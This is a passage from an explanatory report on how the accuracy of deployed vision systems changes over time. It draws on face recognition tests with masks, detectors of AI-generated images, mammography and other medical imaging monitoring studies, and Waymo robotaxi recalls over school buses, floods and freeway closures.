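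Decay alone is a poor guide for choosing a model. The large convolutional network lost the most accuracy in this table but was still the most accurate on later years, more than 8 points ahead of the best frozen encoder. The ranking changed at the longest gaps between training and testing, where every model's accuracy was close to chance. But a gap of 100 years is possible only for models trained on the earliest portraits, so a lack of training data may explain those results as well as drift does.

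The averages also hide large differences between cutoffs. With training through 1944, the frozen encoders lost an average of 21.4 points on later years, compared with 16.7 for the convolutional networks, which reverses the overall pattern. With training through 1978, every family of models did better on later portraits than on those from 1978, and the convolutional networks gained 5.3 points. *Wild-Time* reports a similar recovery: models with a 1970 cutoff were more accurate on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. Accuracy does not have to fall steadily as drift continues, because fashions can return and later pictures can be easier to classify.

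Some of the frozen encoders learned from web images collected long after most of these portraits, so they don't cleanly test training on the past. An encoder with a 1944 cutoff had probably processed many faces with later hairstyles. It still lost more than 20 points on average, perhaps because the final layer had learned to separate the classes using only old portraits.

### Harder pictures or an outdated model?

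A model can do worse on later images because it is out of date or because those images are harder for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by comparing an old model with one trained on the later period. If $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy of a model trained at time $t$ and tested at time $\tau$, the share of achievable accuracy that the old model keeps is

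$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)},$$

with a maximum of 1. In the invented matrix, the model trained through 1950 scores 76 percent on portraits from 1970, and the one trained through 1970 scores 86 percent. The old model therefore keeps 88 percent of what is achievable. Its accuracy has fallen by 20 points since 1950, but only 10 of those points come from being out of date.

On the real portraits, one model trained on images from around 1970 scored about 99 percent on its own period and 77 percent on later ones. Models trained on the later periods must have scored about 86 percent there, since the 1970 model kept about 90 percent of their accuracy. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 came from harder pictures and 9 from an outdated model, so retraining could recover only about 9. Iovine and colleagues also found that male and female portraits overlapped more in later decades when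 plotted by visual features.

Being out of date mattered more on the satellite images. The model with the highest accuracy on its own period, 32.8 percent, scored 21.3 percent on later periods and kept only 63 percent of achievable accuracy. Another started at 30.8 percent, scored 26.8 percent later and kept 80 percent. (These scores are lower than those in *Wild-Time*, at least partly because the models trained on less data at a time.)

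Iovine and colleagues also measured the stability horizon, the number of years for which a model keeps at least a chosen share of achievable accuracy. For ordinary training on satellite images, it was 4.5 years with the share set at 60 percent, a generous standard that allows a model to lose up to 40 percent of achievable accuracy. Because $A(\tau,\tau)$ requires labelled images from the later period, operators can use these measures to find how quickly past models lost accuracy, but not to predict how quickly the present one will.

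### Face masks in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic caused the kind of sudden change that *Wild-Time* excludes. Masks were not new, and a developer could have added them to a training set in 2019. But few travellers had worn them at border controls, where face recognition systems compare each traveller with an earlier photograph.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) measured how masks affected 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which regularly tests such algorithms. Each algorithm compared photographs from applications for immigration benefits with photographs taken at border crossings, after software had added masks to the border photographs. The test used 6.2 million photographs of a million people. Thresholds were strict enough that an algorithm would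 wrongly match at most one impostor in 100,000.

The most accurate algorithms failed to recognise about 0.3 percent of travellers without masks and about 5 percent of those wearing the masks that covered the most. Some algorithms that had failed on fewer than 1 percent of bare faces failed on 20 to 50 percent of masked ones.

The best algorithms' results are good evidence that robustness can carry over. They recognised about 95 percent of travellers with some 70 percent of the face covered, although their developers had not expected a test with masks. NIST tests the algorithms as black boxes and does not know what data they were trained on, so some developers may have trained on covered faces. An operator could not have known from the scores on bare faces whether its own algorithm would fail on 5 percent of masked travellers or on 50 percent.

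In this test, masks mostly led to failures that an operator would notice. Wrong matches between different people became slightly rarer, but more travellers failed to match their own photograph. A border officer can check those travellers by hand. A second attempt often helps when someone has blinked or turned away, but it may not help when they are wearing a mask.

Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 newer algorithms, whose developers knew NIST would test them on masks. The median failure rate on masked faces was about 25 percent lower than before the pandemic, and some developers cut theirs by up to a factor of ten. Even so, the best algorithms still failed on 2.4 to 5 percent of masked faces, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 percent of bare ones. Some algorithms that did well on bare faces failed on 10 to 40 percent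 of masked ones, while a few pre-pandemic algorithms remained among the most accurate. NIST did not know which developers had prepared for masks, so general progress may account for part of the improvement.

The second report also tested a new combination, masks in both photographs, which could arise if an airport photographed masked travellers at check-in and compared them with masked faces at the gate. A mask in only one photograph had made the systems less convenient but no less secure. With masks in both, most algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold, which could let an impostor through. Only two algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, kept their rate of false matches roughly constant.

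All the masks in these tests were digital, with plain colours and a shape fitted to each face. Real masks fit less neatly, and a dark mask can lead a camera to overexpose the skin around the eyes, so real failure rates may have differed. Ngan and colleagues knew of no earlier large, independent public test of masks, even though the simulation needed no technology that was new in 2020.

### Detectors of generated images meet new generators

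Image generators produce new types of anomaly several times a year. A typical detector of generated images learns from real pictures and the output of known generators, much as the detectors in the previous section learned from known faults. Someone who wants to evade it can use a generator released after the detector was trained, without planning an attack.

*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) trained five detectors on human paintings and on pictures from two older generators, then tested them on 10,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer generator with a different architecture. The best detector, built on CLIP, had a balanced accuracy of 99.7 percent on the known generators and 78.3 percent on the new one. Balanced accuracy averages the share of generated pictures caught and the share of human paintings accepted. This detector wrongly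 flagged only 0.2 percent of human paintings but missed 43 percent of the new pictures. The weakest detector missed 58 percent.

Yet the CLIP detector still separated human paintings from the new generator's pictures fairly well, with an AUC of 0.966. Many of the new pictures scored below the old threshold. False alarms were so rare that an operator could have lowered the threshold using human paintings alone, but measuring how many more generated pictures this would catch requires labelled examples from the new generator.

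Detection has also declined on pictures that people posted online. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected 10,866 generated images posted on the social network X between 2023 and 2025, along with the same number of real ones. The table shows the share of generated images that three of the six tested systems detected. RINE and BFree are specialised detectors, and Gemma 3 is a general multimodal model.

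| System | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| BFree | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 82.2% | 62.2% |

The rate of false alarms stayed roughly the same, so an operator who relied on complaints about wrongly flagged photographs would have had no sign that the detectors were missing more and more generated images. By late 2025, RINE's overall accuracy was 54.0 percent on a test where random guessing would score 50 percent.

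The labels in this study are imperfect. They came from fact-checking notes that users had attached to the posts, and from Gemma 3, which read the notes and posts along with the images. This may have favoured Gemma 3 in the later test, where it had only the images. Human checkers agreed with 91 percent of the "AI-generated" labels, so labelling errors are probably too few to explain a fall of 35 points.

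How well a detector works on a new generator depends on how similar that generator is to earlier ones. In *AI-GenBench*, Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) put 36 generators from 2017 to 2024 in order of release and divided them into nine groups of four. They train a detector on all the groups up to a given point, test it on the next one, then retrain it with that group included. They argue that related generators leave similar traces in their images, so detectors struggle mainly when a completely new architecture appears. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) also trained detectors in chronological order, but found that even the best training strategy was no better than guessing on generators three steps ahead.

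More training images do not necessarily help. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures on new generators largely to a lack of variety in training, even in large datasets. Its method, which resembles adversarial training, steers a known generator towards realistic images that the current detector gets wrong, then trains the detector on them. This improved detection of images from generators absent from training, further evidence that robustness training can help beyond the known types.

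The strongest evidence that detectors can transfer to new generators comes from *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), which introduces a detector called FOX. Its average AUC was 0.961 over 33 generators and 0.934 over the 14 released after December 2024, including Midjourney v7, Sora 2 and Nano Banana Pro. Four other detectors trained on the same data scored between 0.825 and 0.888 on those 14. One of the four did as well on the recent generators as on the full set, so newer generators are not harder for every detector. But an AUC does not show how many images a detector will miss at a fixed threshold. The CLIP detector in the study of paintings missed 43 percent despite having a higher AUC than FOX.

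### Which change caused the loss?

Between 2023 and 2025, the generators behind the images on X improved, but the subjects of the pictures, the editing and the compression may have changed too. Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the decline to better generators, which is plausible, but their data cannot rule out the other causes. The school portraits present the same problem, because hairstyles, clothing and picture quality changed together. Even in the study of paintings, more than the generator changed, because Thakur and colleagues made the new pictures with their own prompts and settings and took the older ones from an existing dataset.

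Release date may also be a proxy for how hard a generator's images are to detect. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examined 21 deepfake generators from 2016 to 2024. Detectors tended to do worse on newer ones, but the correlation of −0.30 is weak evidence with so few generators. The study also measured how well a detector's stated confidence matched its accuracy. The match was worse for generators whose images the detector could not distinguish from real ones, and once the study controlled for this, release date made no significant difference. On face swaps, which the detector handled well, its confidence remained fairly reliable for generators from 2016 to 2023.

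Detection can fail even between generators of similar age. *SciFigDetect* (2026) trained detectors to recognise scientific figures made by one of two recent generators, Google's Nano Banana or OpenAI's GPT. Detectors trained on Nano Banana averaged 83.3 percent on its figures and 48.7 percent on GPT's. Those trained on GPT averaged 87.5 percent on its figures and 26.1 percent on Nano Banana's.

The NIST tests avoided the problem by using the same photographs with and without a mask, so the mask must have caused the extra failures. The drawback was that the masks were artificial. A comparable test for generated images would give an old and a new generator the same prompts and save the results at the same size and compression.

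## Monitoring studies of medical imaging systems

Medical imaging provides some of the best evidence on how vision systems perform over years of use. A commercial system usually keeps the same parameters for long periods because regulators control changes to it. Scans are labeled with the date and the machine that made them, and a biopsy or later illness often shows whether the system's output was right. Hospitals also replace scanners and update their software, so a system can start to receive images unlike those it was trained on.

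### The wait for a diagnosis

In breast screening, it can take three years to find out whether an output was correct. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on mammograms (breast X-rays) taken mostly in 2015 and 2016 from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. They checked the women's records from the following 39 months. Of the 2,001 cancers recorded, 876 were found at the original screening visit, 336 between visits and 789 at the next visit.

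The system's sensitivity, the share of cancers it flagged, was 91.3 percent for the cancers found at the original visit but only about 25 percent for the later ones. Its sensitivity for all of them was

$$\frac{0.913\times 876 + 0.250\times 336 + 0.251\times 789}{2001} \approx 54.1\%.$$

An audit straight after the visit would have reported 91.3 percent. Such an early audit counts only the cancers that human readers found, so it cannot reveal any that both the readers and the system missed. The lower figure does not mean that the system overlooked nearly half of all visible tumours, because some had probably not yet formed, and the first human reader flagged only 43.7 percent.

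Small numbers of cancers also make a fall in accuracy hard to notice. Kelly and colleagues later ran the system for about eight weeks at 12 London sites without using its outputs in care. Among 9,266 women, screening found 73 cancers, or about nine a week. With 73 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so chance variation could easily mask a real fall to 85 percent.

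### How a software update changes who gets called back

Like the anomaly detectors described earlier, a screening system typically compares a score with a fixed threshold. The recall rate is the share of all women whom the system or a reader would call back for more tests. (It differs from a detector's recall, which is the same as sensitivity.)

Suppose a software update sharpens every mammogram. Two neighbouring pixels that had brightness values of 100 and 120 now have 95 and 125, so the difference grows from 20 to 30. The network responds more strongly to these sharper edges, and every score rises by 0.15, but the threshold stays at 0.40.

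| | Scores before | Flagged before | Scores after | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten healthy women | 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.18, 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.38, 0.55 | 1 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.27, 0.33, 0.35, 0.39, 0.43, 0.48, 0.53, 0.70 | 4 |
| Two women with cancer | 0.45, 0.70 | 2 | 0.60, 0.85 | 2 |

The false-positive rate rises from 10 to 40 percent and the recall rate from 25 to 50 percent. The AUC stays at 0.95 because the women are still ranked in the same order, and a new threshold of 0.55 would restore the earlier rates. If the update had instead lowered every score by 0.20, the system would have flagged no healthy women but missed one of the two cancers, and a hospital that tracked only false positives would have mistaken this for an improvement.

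Something similar happened in Grampian, a region of Scotland, where four mammography machines received a software upgrade on different dates. Before the upgrade, a commercial AI system would have recalled 8 to 13 percent of women in a typical month. Afterwards it would have recalled 24 to 39 percent, although the AI had not changed and the first human reader's recall rate stayed roughly the same. The jump followed the upgrade on each machine, so a coincidental change in the women attending is unlikely to explain it. De Vries, Lip and colleagues paused changes to the machines' hardware and software when they tested a later version of this AI in the same service (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026).

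The Google system had a similar problem in London. Its threshold came from images taken around 2016, and by late 2023 it was too low. The system would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. Yet its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images. After two weeks, Kelly and colleagues had no long-term outcomes, so they used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy and raised the threshold. The rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent, but the rate at the second service was still well above the human reader's.

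New machines were probably one cause. In the earlier study, the system recalled 10.9 percent of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3 percent of those imaged on an older one. But the human readers had also become more selective, and the mix of patients had changed.

### Correcting the scores without diagnoses

In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) measured how well a threshold chosen for one make of scanner works on others. They trained a ResNet-50 on mammograms from 12,285 cases, then used 3,221 cases from a Hologic scanner to choose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity (the share of healthy cases the system leaves unflagged). They applied this threshold unchanged to about 4,000 cases from each of three other makes.

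The AUC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. The largest failure was on an IMS Giotto scanner, where Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.295. These images came from Hungary and the others in the test from the UK, so differences between the patients may have contributed.

Roschewitz and colleagues corrected the scores without using any diagnoses from the new scanner. Their method replaces each score with the one that has the same rank on the old scanner. For example, a score higher than 90 percent of those on the Giotto scanner becomes the score that was higher than 90 percent of those on the Hologic scanner. The correction raised Youden's index to 0.651. 250 cases from the new scanner were enough for it to work well. On the Siemens and GE scanners, it restored the balance but left the index almost unchanged, at about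 0.59 and 0.64. It also kept the balance steady in simulations of a gradual change of scanner and of a sharpening update.

The correction assumes that the disease is about as common as before. If an outbreak raises the share of patients scoring above the threshold from 5 to 10 percent, matching the ranks would push half of those patients back below it and hide the outbreak. The correction also cannot help if a new scanner causes more healthy patients to score above sick ones.

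### When a new threshold is not enough

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found that a new threshold did not fully correct a commercial system's uneven performance across machines. They ran the system on 22,673 mammograms taken in a Swiss screening programme in 2022 and 2023. The women had 130 known cancers, including 15 diagnosed within a year of a mammogram that readers had judged unsuspicious. The table compares one threshold for all machines with a separate threshold for each.

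| Machine | Cancers | False positives, one threshold | Sensitivity, one threshold | False positives, own threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 23.1% | 90.5% | 12.4% | 87.8% |
| GE | 21 | 22.4% | 90.5% | 16.9% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 35 | 4.6% | 65.7% | 8.0% | 77.1% |

The system missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine with a single threshold and still missed eight with a separate one, while two human readers working together missed two. Blum and colleagues chose the separate thresholds using the same mammograms on which they measured the results, so the figures in the last two columns may be too favourable. Because there were only 35 cancers, the true sensitivity on the Philips machine with its own threshold could be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent.

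An executive of the company that makes the system said it was trained on about 6 million images from more than 100 sites, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Philips images may therefore have been rare or absent in training. The women imaged on the three machines differed somewhat, but Philips images still scored about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale after adjustment for age, breast density and medical history.

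### Changed images, changed accuracy and effects on patients

A report of drift can mean that the images changed, that the system became less accurate, or that patients received different care. Any of these can happen without the others.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) analysed 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients at a Canadian hospital group, dated 2016 to 2020. The arrival of COVID-19 changed the images during this period. A classifier screened the X-rays for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, while a drift detector compared samples of 500 recent images with 500 earlier ones, using a compressed version of each image and the classifier's outputs. The detector registered the pandemic's first wave after a delay, but the classifier's average AUC stayed about the same.

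This is good evidence that images can change markedly without a fall in measured accuracy, but weaker evidence that the classifier could cope with COVID-19. The disease was not among the 14 labelled findings, so the AUC does not measure whether the classifier failed to recognise it. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can distort automatic labels too.

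*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* shows mathematically why a drift alarm need not mean a loss of accuracy. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) studied two public chest X-ray classifiers, each of which condenses an image into a list $h$ of 1,024 numbers and then calculates its outputs as

$$z = Wh + b,$$

where $W$ and $b$ are fixed. If a change $\delta$ in the list satisfies $W\delta = 0$, the outputs stay exactly the same. For these classifiers, that is true of changes in 1,013 of 1,024 independent directions. In six tests with such changes, a monitor that examined a summary of the list raised an alarm every time, and a monitor that examined five of the outputs never did.

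Badea and colleagues also altered X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The first monitor raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the second in 52 percent. The average change in the output probabilities best predicted how much the classifiers' probability errors grew, but the internal list was better at predicting losses in AUC. Operators therefore need to decide which kind of error matters before choosing a monitor. Neither classifier met the accuracy standard the researchers had set in advance, so these results may not apply to more accurate ones.

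A system can also become less accurate before it affects any patients. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys whose performance dropped sharply when it ran on new patients, before its outputs guided care. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. The images also looked different, even after the same processing. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney improved its AUC only slightly, so those two differences may not have been the main cause of the drop.

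When a system does guide care, people may catch its errors. In the Grampian trial of 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 whom two human readers had decided not to recall. After another review, clinicians recalled 55 of them, 11 of whom had cancer. Reviewing the other 1,290 took time but led to no recalls. Finding the 11 extra cancers is direct evidence that the AI benefited patients, but de Vries and colleagues did not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to count missed cancers.

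### Systems that performed well in use

The largest success in these studies is a Google system that screens people with diabetes in India for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked the system's performance after it had screened about 600,000 patients. They took random samples roughly every three months from 2019 to 2023, and eye specialists graded 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. For the most serious stages of retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 97.0 percent and its specificity was 96.4 percent.

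Specialists found these stages in 146 patients. The system rated four of them as having only moderate disease, but that was enough for a referral, so it still referred all 146. By the rule of three, the share of such patients it fails to refer could still be as high as about 2 percent. It failed to refer 3.7 percent of patients with a wider group of sight-threatening conditions, including damage near the centre of the retina.

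The system can also abstain, which may have helped. It judged 20.9 percent of the photographs too poor to grade for retinopathy, compared with 13.1 percent for the specialists. The screening programme also referred the patients whose photographs the system could not grade. The accuracy figures exclude ungradable photographs and those on which the specialists could not agree, so they leave out some of the hardest cases.

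Brant and colleagues published one result for the whole period instead of a trend. The 146 serious cases average about eight per quarter, too few to rule out a temporary fall in sensitivity. The study shows that the system performed well overall, but not that its accuracy was constant.

Two studies of prostate tissue provide more direct evidence of stability. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) compared a model's cancer grades with reference grades for samples collected from 1998 to 2015. Agreement stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 across five periods, where 1 is perfect. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), researchers scanned the same slides on three machines. Three models each gave most slides the same grade on every machine, and most differences were a single grade. Changing scanners can therefore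 have little effect, although it disrupted the mammography systems.

Some apparent declines may also reflect a different balance between missed cases and false alarms. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) evaluated a commercial detector of blood clots in the lungs. Its sensitivity was 86.8 percent, lower than the 94.9 percent in the maker's submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but its specificity was higher, at 99.1 percent compared with 90.1 percent. Youden's index, which combines the two measures, was therefore almost the same, at 0.86 compared with 0.85 in the submission. For clots found on scans made for other reasons, the index was 0.73, compared with 0.80 in the submission. Smaller clots further out in the lungs are harder to detect, so a different mix of patients could explain part of this gap.

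*High Time for Pathology AI* describes decline over time as a risk, not a certainty. It cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91 percent of 128 model-dataset combinations from several fields. It cautions that this figure is not an estimate of how many pathology systems will degrade.

### What monitoring can miss

Monitoring can reveal failures unrelated to a model's accuracy. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly runs of one brain-imaging algorithm fell to zero after someone changed the description attached to a series of scans, because the routing software did not recognise the new description. Robustness training could not have prevented this, since the images never reached the algorithm.

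Rare conditions are much harder to monitor. If a condition affects one patient in 10,000, a hospital that checks 400 random images a quarter will find an example about once every six years. Even common changes can require large samples. In Kore and colleagues' experiments, the drift detector registered a 40 percent increase in male patients with samples of 4,000 images but not with samples of 500. A hospital that takes 20 chest X-rays a day would need 200 days to collect 4,000.

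An audit sample can also become unrepresentative. In an invented example similar to one from Kore and colleagues, a system raises false alarms for 8 percent of men and 20 percent of women. A hospital whose patients are 90 percent men audits 90 men and 10 women each month, and finds a false-alarm rate of 9.2 percent. If its patients become 90 percent women but the audit sample stays the same, the audit will still give 9.2 percent, while the true rate will be 18.8 percent.

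The published studies probably come from unusually well-equipped hospitals. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, write that radiology AI commonly goes unmonitored after deployment. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes existing monitoring as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback and occasional audits. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), most community hospitals lack practical tools for checking these systems, and their scanning procedures are less standardised than those of academic centres. New types of anomaly may therefore be more common in the hospitals least able to detect them.

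*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if a system reports normal X-rays on its own, hospitals lose the radiologists' readings they could have used to audit its results. Reports of harm are a poor substitute, because hospitals report few of the problems that medical devices cause. The article suggests that radiologists continue to read a random sample of the X-rays the system classes as normal.

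## Safety records of robotaxis

Robotaxis work in less controlled surroundings than hospital scanners, and their failures in the United States are on public record. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the regulator, NHTSA, and describe the fault, the events that revealed it and the remedy. For a driverless car, the remedy is usually a software update, often made while the cars stay in service. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the industry, filed six such reports between May 2025 and November 2026. Together they give a dated list of situations that its software handled badly, but Waymo wrote them itself and described the causes only briefly.

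### Failures of perception and of decision

A driving system can fail to recognise a hazard, which is a perception failure, or it can recognise the hazard and still choose the wrong action, which is a decision failure. Suppose a car approaches water on the road, and its software puts the probability that the water is too deep at $p$. Driving on costs $b$ if the water is too deep and nothing otherwise. Stopping always costs $a$, because another car might run into the back. The expected cost of driving on is $pb$, so the car should stop when

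$$p > \frac{a}{b}.$$

If entering deep water is 20 times as bad as stopping, the car should stop whenever $p$, its estimated probability of deep water, is above 5 percent. Software that gives a $p$ of 1 percent for a road under a metre of water has a perception failure. But if the developers had treated deep water as only twice as bad as stopping, the car would stop only above 50 percent, and would drive into the water even with a reasonable estimate of 30 percent. Training on more pictures of floods can correct the perception failure, but it doesn't change the stopping threshold.

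Waymo's reports do not always distinguish errors in detecting an obstacle from errors in responding to it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, Waymo attributes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers to how its software either detected or responded to them. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions from December 2022 to April 2024, and Waymo disclosed nine more, none with injuries. Waymo had identified these barriers as a weakness before NHTSA began its investigation. It finished installing new software in December 2024 and reported that the update made such collisions much less likely, but did not report that it had eliminated them.

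### School buses

US drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then set off again too early. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had approached a bus from a side street and passed in front of it.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo traces the fault to a software release of 20 August. The software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way.

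This was a decision failure that arose from a Waymo update rather than a change on the roads. The update had altered how the system responded to a familiar scene, so no amount of driving with the earlier software could have revealed the fault.

Waymo found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and that the company declined.

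Violations continued after the update. Education Week (2026) describes one on 19 December, when a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists two more in January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March.

One of the January violations had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. On 12 January, the car's software sent a question to a remote agent in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, attributes the violation to the agent, who had misidentified the bus. A change to the software's priorities could not have prevented that mistake. Recognition may have been a problem in other cases too, since Koopman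 quotes a statement in which Waymo mentions collecting data with the school district on different bus-light patterns.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations, in which vehicles illegally passed school buses, happened after Waymo said it had deployed the corrective update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The exact number after the update is uncertain. Wilson gives 19 in Austin, but *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA email sent a week after Waymo finished the update, already gave 19 as the total. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the school district had counted 24 by mid-January. In response to the inquiry,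 Waymo said it had received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026, although that period includes the summer holidays.

Several faults caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses, and the company's first remedy dealt with one of them. This is good evidence that correcting a known failure can leave much of it in place. The remedy may still have helped, but its effect is unclear because the number of school buses the cars encountered before and after it is unknown.

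Human drivers also often break the laws on stopping for school buses. Education Week cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million violations a year. On 12 January, six vehicles passed the same stopped bus, including a Waymo car and a passenger car behind it. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers would require knowing how often each meets a stopped school bus.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio during severe weather. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo states that the software detected water that might be impassable and the car slowed but drove on. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that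 might drive onto closed freeways*.

The software detected the hazard, so this looks mainly like a decision failure. Perception may also have contributed, since a camera captures the water's surface but not its depth. In the inequality above, the estimate of $p$ may have been too low or the threshold too high, and it is unclear from Waymo's brief account which was the case.

On the same day, Waymo barred its cars from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, using weather controls and changes to its maps. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. Carscoops' *Waymo's Self-Driving Brain Can't Spot A Closed Freeway* describes another car that spent nearly an hour in floodwater in Atlanta, apparently in May. The April limits applied to faster roads, so they may not have covered that location. Waymo also paused service in several cities after its cars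 repeatedly encountered flooded roads.

### Closed freeways and the California ban

The next recall combined both kinds of failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure on 18 May. Waymo says that in the Bay Area events the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger said his car had sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance.

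Twelve of the 13 entries are from two days, probably because several cars with the same software reached the same closures. The 13 entries therefore represent far fewer than 13 independent events, like the 50 log entries from a single dust storm in the earlier example.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events and again after those in the Bay Area. On 16 June it began installing software that recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also gave remote staff more scope to help. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

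In the autumn, Waymo's robotaxis entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police on Interstate 280 the next day. The police were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, for instance while workers clear debris.

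California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Its spokesman told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active construction zones, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of 18 May. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

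According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other US markets too, but continued to serve ordinary streets. It also filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over a problem with closed freeway lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, and its public statement attributed them only to "unusual circumstances". On 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and its driverless cars remained off the freeways.

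There were 13 entries over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. The autumn incidents show that the June software did not make the cars reliable around freeway closures in general. The counts do not rule out some effect, because Waymo expanded its California service in August, the two recalls may define an incident differently, and the number of freeway miles in each period is unknown.

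### A police officer hidden from view

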